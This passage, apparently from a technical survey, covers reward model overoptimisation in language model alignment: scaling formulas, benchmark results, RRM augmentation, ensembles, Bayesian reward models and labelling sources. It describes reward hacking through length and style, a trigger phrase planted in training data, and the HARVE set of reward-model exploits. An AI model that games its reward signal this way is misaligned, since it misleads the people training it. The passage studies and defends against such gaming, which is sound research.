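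*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same kind of curve fits direct preference optimisation and its relatives, so overoptimisation occurs even without a separate reward model.

### How much improvement the data can support

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how the best achievable gain grows with the number of comparisons, a relationship for which the 2022 study had no clear formula. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p.

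M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about any others. On average, at most 2pM of those responses suit a given prompt, which limits how good the best of them is likely to be. The divergence K sets a second limit, because a policy that stays close to the original can't always choose the best response even if it knows which one that is. Together these give

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

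If p is 0.5 and the divergence isn't the constraint, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6σ and 300,000 allow 5.0σ. Five hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only 40%. The formula also suggests letting the policy move about 2.3 more units of divergence for every tenfold increase in comparisons, since ln 10 is about 2.3.

Independent rewards are a strong assumption, because they imply that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair, however similar, whereas a reward network is useful mainly because it generalises. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the formula experimentally. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and trained proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. They then applied each proxy to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward at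 any n.

For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(ln M) plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%, so returns clearly diminish. The exact formula is less certain, because a curve in ln M explained 99.0% and fitted slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies without label noise, √(ln M) had a clearer advantage.

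Aouad and colleagues found each peak from the gold model's scores. A developer with only stored comparisons sees the measured reward, which doesn't show where the peak is. Like many of the robot experiments, both studies use scripted labels, which lack the disagreement found among people.

Malik and colleagues evaluated 113 reward models by using each to choose the best of 16 responses, and found that performance had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The scores were a much poorer guide when they trained the same policy with PPO on each of 17 reward models. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similarly good policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those in the PPO run, even if it scored highly on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues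 therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a leading reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished one.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each of several reward models. Before this training, the Llama model averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Training with an earlier Skywork reward model lowered the average to 31.6, although that reward model was about 93% accurate on the first version of RewardBench. Training with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model raised the average to 40.9.

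### RRM: responses to other prompts

Length and style are easy to exploit because they correlate with quality in many datasets. If the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, a model can predict 80% of the labels just by counting tokens. RM-Bench measures this with pairs in which the worse answer has the more polished style. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters chose correctly in 42.1% of these pairs, worse than guessing, and the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM scored 54.0%. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model reached 86.5%, so better data can solve much of the problem.

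Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, changed the training pairs instead. They argue that ordinary pairs can't show whether a judge preferred a response for how well it answered the prompt or for a feature such as bold text, because both responses always fit the prompt. Their method, robust reward model training, adds responses from other records. For each prompt, it takes the two original responses and four responses to two other prompts, and labels the new pairs by fixed rules:

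1. A response to the right prompt beats a response to another prompt. This applies even to the response that the judge originally rejected, and gives 8 pairs.
2. Two responses to other prompts tie. This gives 6 pairs.

Suppose the prompt asks for a pasta recipe, and the borrowed responses include a long, neatly formatted essay on tax law and a short remark about football. Neither answers the question, so the pair is a tie, and a model that rewards length or formatting will have a high loss. If the essay is instead paired with a short, plain recipe, the recipe is preferred.

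The original dataset had 700,000 pairs, so the rules could produce almost 10 million more. Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested an ordinary reward model on half of these and kept the pairs where its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. The final set had 2.4 million pairs, which implies that the ordinary model was wrong by that much on about a third of the pairs tested. Their reward model reads both responses together and predicts the winner, instead of scoring each separately.

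On the first version of RewardBench, the augmentation raised average accuracy from 80.61% to 84.15%. The gain came from difficult chat questions, up from 51.54% to 65.57%, and safety, up from 78.54% to 83.90%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%.

The next table compares the resulting policies with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to open-ended prompts. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

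| How the policy uses the reward model | Augmented | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 responses | No | 57.62 | 40.52 | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 responses | Yes | 63.03 | 62.82 | 1,770 |
| Direct preference optimisation | No | 41.07 | 33.46 | 2,416 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Yes | 43.31 | 52.49 | 1,723 |

Direct preference optimisation's 19-point gain in the second-to-last column shrinks to about 2 points without the length correction, so the main benefit there is a similar win rate with much shorter answers. ODIN, which separates length from quality inside the reward model, had a length-controlled win rate of 48.29 with even shorter answers. The tied pairs contributed little, since leaving them out lowered the rate only from 52.49 to 51.73.

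Length was already a known problem, so Liu, Xiong and colleagues also tested an artificial one. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data, then put it in front of randomly chosen new responses. With ordinary training, best-of-n sampling favoured responses with the phrase. Training on the augmented data reduced this preference, even though the augmentation rules did not describe the phrase.

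Both rules concern features that don't depend on the prompt, so they can't correct a reward model that, for instance, gives high scores to responses that flatter the user by agreeing with an opinion in the prompt. The first rule can also rank responses wrongly. If the prompt asks for help with a crime and the judge rejected a response that gave it, the rule still ranks that response above a harmless answer to another question. The higher safety score suggests that such errors did little harm on average.

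### Ensembles and uncertain weights

RRM is meant to remove errors from the reward model. Ensembles are used to detect them, as in OPRL, by training several reward models and looking for disagreement. For language models, each response usually gets the ensemble's average score or, as a rough form of pessimism, a more cautious score such as the lowest.

Suppose three reward models score a plain, correct answer 2, 2 and 3, and a strange answer 9, 1 and 0. Ranking by average score favours the strange answer, 3.3 to 2.3, because one model greatly overrates it. Ranking by lowest score favours the correct answer, 2 to 0. But if all three models overrate confident claims and score a confidently wrong answer 4, 4 and 5, that answer beats the correct one under either rule, and the models' agreement makes the mistake look well supported.

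According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), several studies found that ensembles slow over-optimisation but don't prevent it. The paper also found RRM's augmentation effective.

Reward models are likely to share errors because they have so much in common, and an ensemble of related models is less varied than their names and sizes suggest. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the first RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that INF-ORM, which has 70 billion parameters, shares part of its training data's history with an earlier Skywork model that has 8 billion.

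Bayesian text reward models usually keep one network and replace its final weights w with a probability distribution, as Bayesian REX did for games. If C is the covariance matrix of that distribution, the uncertainty about the difference between two responses' scores is √(vᵀCv), where v is the difference between their lists h. This takes far less computation than training several large networks. *RewardUQ* and the Bayesian non-negative reward model, both from 2026, belong to this family. But samples from the distribution differ only in their final weights, so they share even more than the members of an ensemble do. If the network gives a true and a false statement nearly the same list of numbers, v is close to zero and so is the estimated uncertainty, even if the scores are very wrong.

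*HARVE* (2026) offers evidence about where such errors lie. Its test contains 1,203 pairs, each matching a good response with one that exploits a weakness of reward models, and covers 13 kinds of exploit. The study tested eight reward models, all scalar, and found severe failures on particular kinds of exploit. The proposed repair edits only w. It uses a small set of examples to find the directions in the list h that distinguish exploits from good responses, then removes the part of w that points along them. If w is (2, 1) and the second number in h signals an exploit, the new weights are (2, 0).

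This edit made the reward models more robust and preserved their general accuracy, so the networks must already have represented much of the difference between a good response and an exploit, but the final weights used it wrongly. That is encouraging for Bayesian methods, because a distribution over w could in principle represent uncertainty about those directions, though only if the stored comparisons did not resolve it. If judges consistently preferred longer answers, the posterior will assign high probability to length being good. HARVE avoids this problem by using examples of the exploits, so it can correct only the kinds that someone has already found.

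### Human labels, AI labels and checkable answers

Published work on open reward models shows several ways to rely less on fixed human comparisons. In Skywork-Reward-V2, people checked under 2% of the training pairs, and language models or reward models judged the rest. The human labels still had a large influence, because they guided the language models and trained one of the two filters. Published work on open models doesn't establish how much the leading AI companies still rely on fixed human comparisons in 2026.

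For mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer against the known solution or run tests on it, so no preference label is needed. Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe growing interest in such rule-based rewards. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest something similar for reasoning tasks, where their own augmentation had lowered accuracy. Written criteria extend the idea to tasks that can be only partly checked, and *Skill-RM* also tests its judge as a source of reward for training models to follow instructions.

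Other methods combine old labels with new responses. To train their policies, Liu, Xiong and colleagues used a language model to generate five new responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on the old comparisons to pick the best and worst. The training pairs were therefore close to what the policy would write, which improves coverage of the responses, but the reward model's errors carried over into the new labels.

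Stored human judgements are hardest to replace where there is no correct answer to check. Language models classified about a quarter of the Skywork pairs as subjective. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues had pairs from the gold set relabelled, language models without human guidance matched the original label on 63% of the subjective pairs. People without AI tools matched it on 76%, and language models given similar human-labelled examples matched it on 84%. The last figure partly reflects how the gold labels were made, since the original annotators had also used language models.
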